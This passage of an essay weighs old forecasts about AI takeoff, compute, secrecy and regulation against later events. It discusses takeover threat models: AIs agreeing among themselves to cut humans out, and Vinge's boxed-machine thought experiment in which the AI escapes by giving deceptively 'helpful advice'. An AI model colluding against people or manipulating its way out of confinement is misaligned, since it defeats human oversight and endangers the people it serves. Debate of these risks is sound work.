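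Which side did better depends on how much weight each question deserves. Yudkowsky has claimed that his expectations have held up better than Hanson's. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also treats Hanson's case for gradual change as less relevant than it was in 2008, because that case relied on brain emulations, and machine learning has progressed much faster. But Hanson did better on the questions that bear most directly on their dispute. If AI projects can copy one another's discoveries, a single project can't easily get far ahead.

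Yudkowsky had reason to think otherwise, because every project at the conferences he attended had its own design. He compared the projects to species that can't exchange genes. Hanson answered that new technologies often begin in many different forms and later converge. This happened to AI when most developers adopted neural networks and then one kind of network, the Transformer. People can now sometimes merge two networks of the same design by averaging the numbers inside them.

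### Deep insight or vast computing power

Yudkowsky's view of computing power was more extreme than the table suggests. He thought a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996, might be able to run a mind about as capable as a human's. In 1998 he wrote that he would have given Eurisko, Lenat's decades-old program, a 5 percent chance of starting the Singularity. In 2011 he expected the breakthrough to come from "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that could reprogram itself, built by a small team with a few new insights.

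Hanson compared this to the villains in James Bond films, who invent everything on a private island with a staff in matching jumpsuits.

Nobody has built powerful AI in a basement. Hibbard came much closer in 2003, when he expected the strongest systems to run on computers costing billions of dollars, and in 2005, when he named Google and Microsoft among the likely competitors. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* attributes AlexNet's importance less to its algorithm than to its makers' use of graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network in a week. Anders Sandberg had suggested something similar in 1998, when he wrote that the industry might turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel if chips failed to improve as expected.

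Like Yudkowsky, Alexander Chislenko expected too little from computing power. He wrote in 1998 that if researchers could model a small insect's intelligence and then got a million times the speed and memory, they would have "a lot of very fast insects", and that further progress would need better design methods. But larger networks did learn to do new kinds of things. *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* argues that scale was the main reason for every big improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-6. This is one commentator's view, and it probably gives too little credit to the people who found the methods that benefit from scale. Chislenko was right only in that somebody first had to find a method that could use the extra power.

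Hanson and Yudkowsky were each half right about knowledge in their 2008 debate. Hanson argued that a mind is like New York, which is powerful because of the countless things in it rather than its street plan, so a machine would need to inherit much of what people already know. Language models did inherit it, by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. But Hanson had hoped that programmers would enter the knowledge by hand, as the makers of Cyc did. Yudkowsky saw that this wouldn't work, because what mattered was the ability to learn.

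Yudkowsky also expected success in AI to require understanding how intelligence works. In a 2008 post he made fun of people who hoped to get AI from big enough networks, big enough databases or the sheer size of the Internet. He said these proposals all let people believe they could build an intelligence without that understanding. He admitted that this belief could be true, and that some of the methods would work with enough resources, but he thought such hopes were usually unjustified.

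This expectation was justified. Developers now build very capable systems whose inner workings they understand poorly. Yudkowsky forecast the technology badly, but the outcome makes part of his warning more relevant. In December 2008 he described the default case as an AI whose builders had only "shallow insights". He wanted designers to understand their creation well enough to guarantee its values. He worried that people could go a long way without that understanding, and the industry has shown that they can.

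METR's work also complicates the verdict on method. If Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in computing power, most of it must have come from better algorithms, data or ways of working. The field got this far through computing power, but ideas may matter more from now on, especially if machines begin to produce them.

### Secrecy and competitors

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not depend on a takeoff measured in days, and that one lasting two years would still support it. He calculated that a processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he considered this whole range narrow. Hanson objected that if people could see such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult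 but hardly unheard of.

So far, leading developers haven't behaved like UberTool. They use their tools to make better tools, but they also sell them, and a company that sells access to its best models can't hide their capabilities for long. However, METR needed data on unreleased models, which shows that a company's latest work can be ahead of what the public sees.

Hanson had listed conditions that would keep competitors close together, including information leaks, shared standards and shares in one another's companies. Yudkowsky agreed that all of these were factors. Sandberg had argued in 1998 that there would be earlier prototypes and rival groups when superintelligence arrived. So far Hanson and Sandberg have been right, since several companies are competing at the frontier. But a close race can still end with one winner if the last stage is fast enough.

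Yudkowsky also identified a weak point in Hanson's position. He wrote that it was much easier to argue that AIs won't leave one another behind than that AIs as a group won't leave humans behind. If they didn't care about people, they could simply agree among themselves to cut people out. Hanson thought this would be far from simple, because selfish AIs would depend on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace with one another, and an attack on humans would threaten those institutions. Nobody can test either view until AIs hold property or power of their own.

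### Laws

Vinge expected laws to fail. He wrote in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it. He argued that each advance in automation brought such economic and military advantages that any country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable, while Hibbard thought that public pressure could eventually produce effective ones.

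Governments have passed laws on AI, but none bans developing superhuman intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, work to reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

This resembles the rule that Hibbard drafted in 2003, which also imposed duties above a computing threshold. He guessed that regulation should begin at 10¹⁵ operations per second, meaning to catch only giant machines, but a single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about that many in low-precision arithmetic. The Act counts the total computation used in training, and a single H100 would need more than 300 years to reach the limit. That threshold will also become outdated if developers find ways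 to get the same abilities from less computation, but the Act allows the European Commission to change it.

It was wrong to think that officials couldn't write enforceable rules about advanced AI. But Yudkowsky cared about whether such rules would make a superintelligence any safer, which is a separate question, and Congress, which he had in mind, has passed no comparable rules. Vinge's prediction, read strictly, also hasn't been disproved. No major power has tried to stop the development of more capable AI, so nobody knows whether a ban would hold.

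Vinge also predicted that any built-in rules strict enough to be effective would make an AI clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. Yet the leading companies sell models trained to refuse some requests, and customers buy them in huge numbers. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because he was talking about restrictions on a superhuman mind, and refusing to help with a crime only slightly reduces the usefulness of today's models.

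In December 2008 Hanson predicted that if most AI researchers agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons. Many prominent researchers have since come to share at least some of the concern. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Regulation remains much lighter than it is for nuclear weapons, but Hanson's condition hasn't clearly been met, because signing such a statement doesn't commit anyone to Yudkowsky's whole argument.

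### The same arguments now

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the Institute's case in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that the endpoint is easier to predict than the path. In their view, someone who can't say when superhuman AI will arrive or which company will build it can still be justified in predicting that it will kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods.

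Yudkowsky needs this distinction because he predicted the path poorly. He was wrong about dates, how much computing power AI would take, and who would build it. Bostrom made a similar point with the example of a traveller whose arrival is easier to predict than her position along the way. The point is sound, but wrong predictions about the path can still be evidence against a prediction about the endpoint if the same theory produced both.

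Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on a few deep insights, so he expected that a small team would build advanced AI and that its intelligence would jump suddenly. The failure of the first expectation is a reason to be less sure of the second. He also thought that a very intelligent machine need not share its makers' values. That claim doesn't depend on who builds the machine or what it costs, so the success of large companies with large computers is no evidence against it. His failed forecasts therefore give more reason to doubt a sudden takeoff than to doubt that the goals of AI are a problem.

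*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as now the main defender of gradual change. In a 2018 essay, he revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added others, yet he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Hanson had made a similar concession in 2011, when he told the audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to work on it, though he considered the chance small. For someone deciding how to prepare, the difference between a small chance and one in three matters more than the label "gradualist", since a one in three chance of disaster would change most people's plans.

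In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that, since nobody knows which risks will prove serious, governments should concentrate on resilience. Rather than rely on one forecast, governments would strengthen the defences and institutions that limit the damage from many kinds of failure. Crow and Sarewitz had recommended much the same preparation for nanotechnology. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy because organisations take a long time to change how they work, an argument More had made in 1998.

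Resilience is a good policy for many possible futures and would help against misuse of existing systems, but it works only if people can recover from the failures that occur. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to several decades in which technology spread gradually, and Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that no earlier technology was more intelligent than its users. The record so far can't settle which side is right, because both accept the same facts about it.

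Nobody has yet tested whether people could safely confine a superhuman machine, because nobody has built one. Drexler believed that people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge disagreed, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. In one month of the masters' time, the prisoner would have more than 80,000 years to think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The behaviour of weaker systems can make one view look more plausible, but it can't show what a superhuman machine would do.
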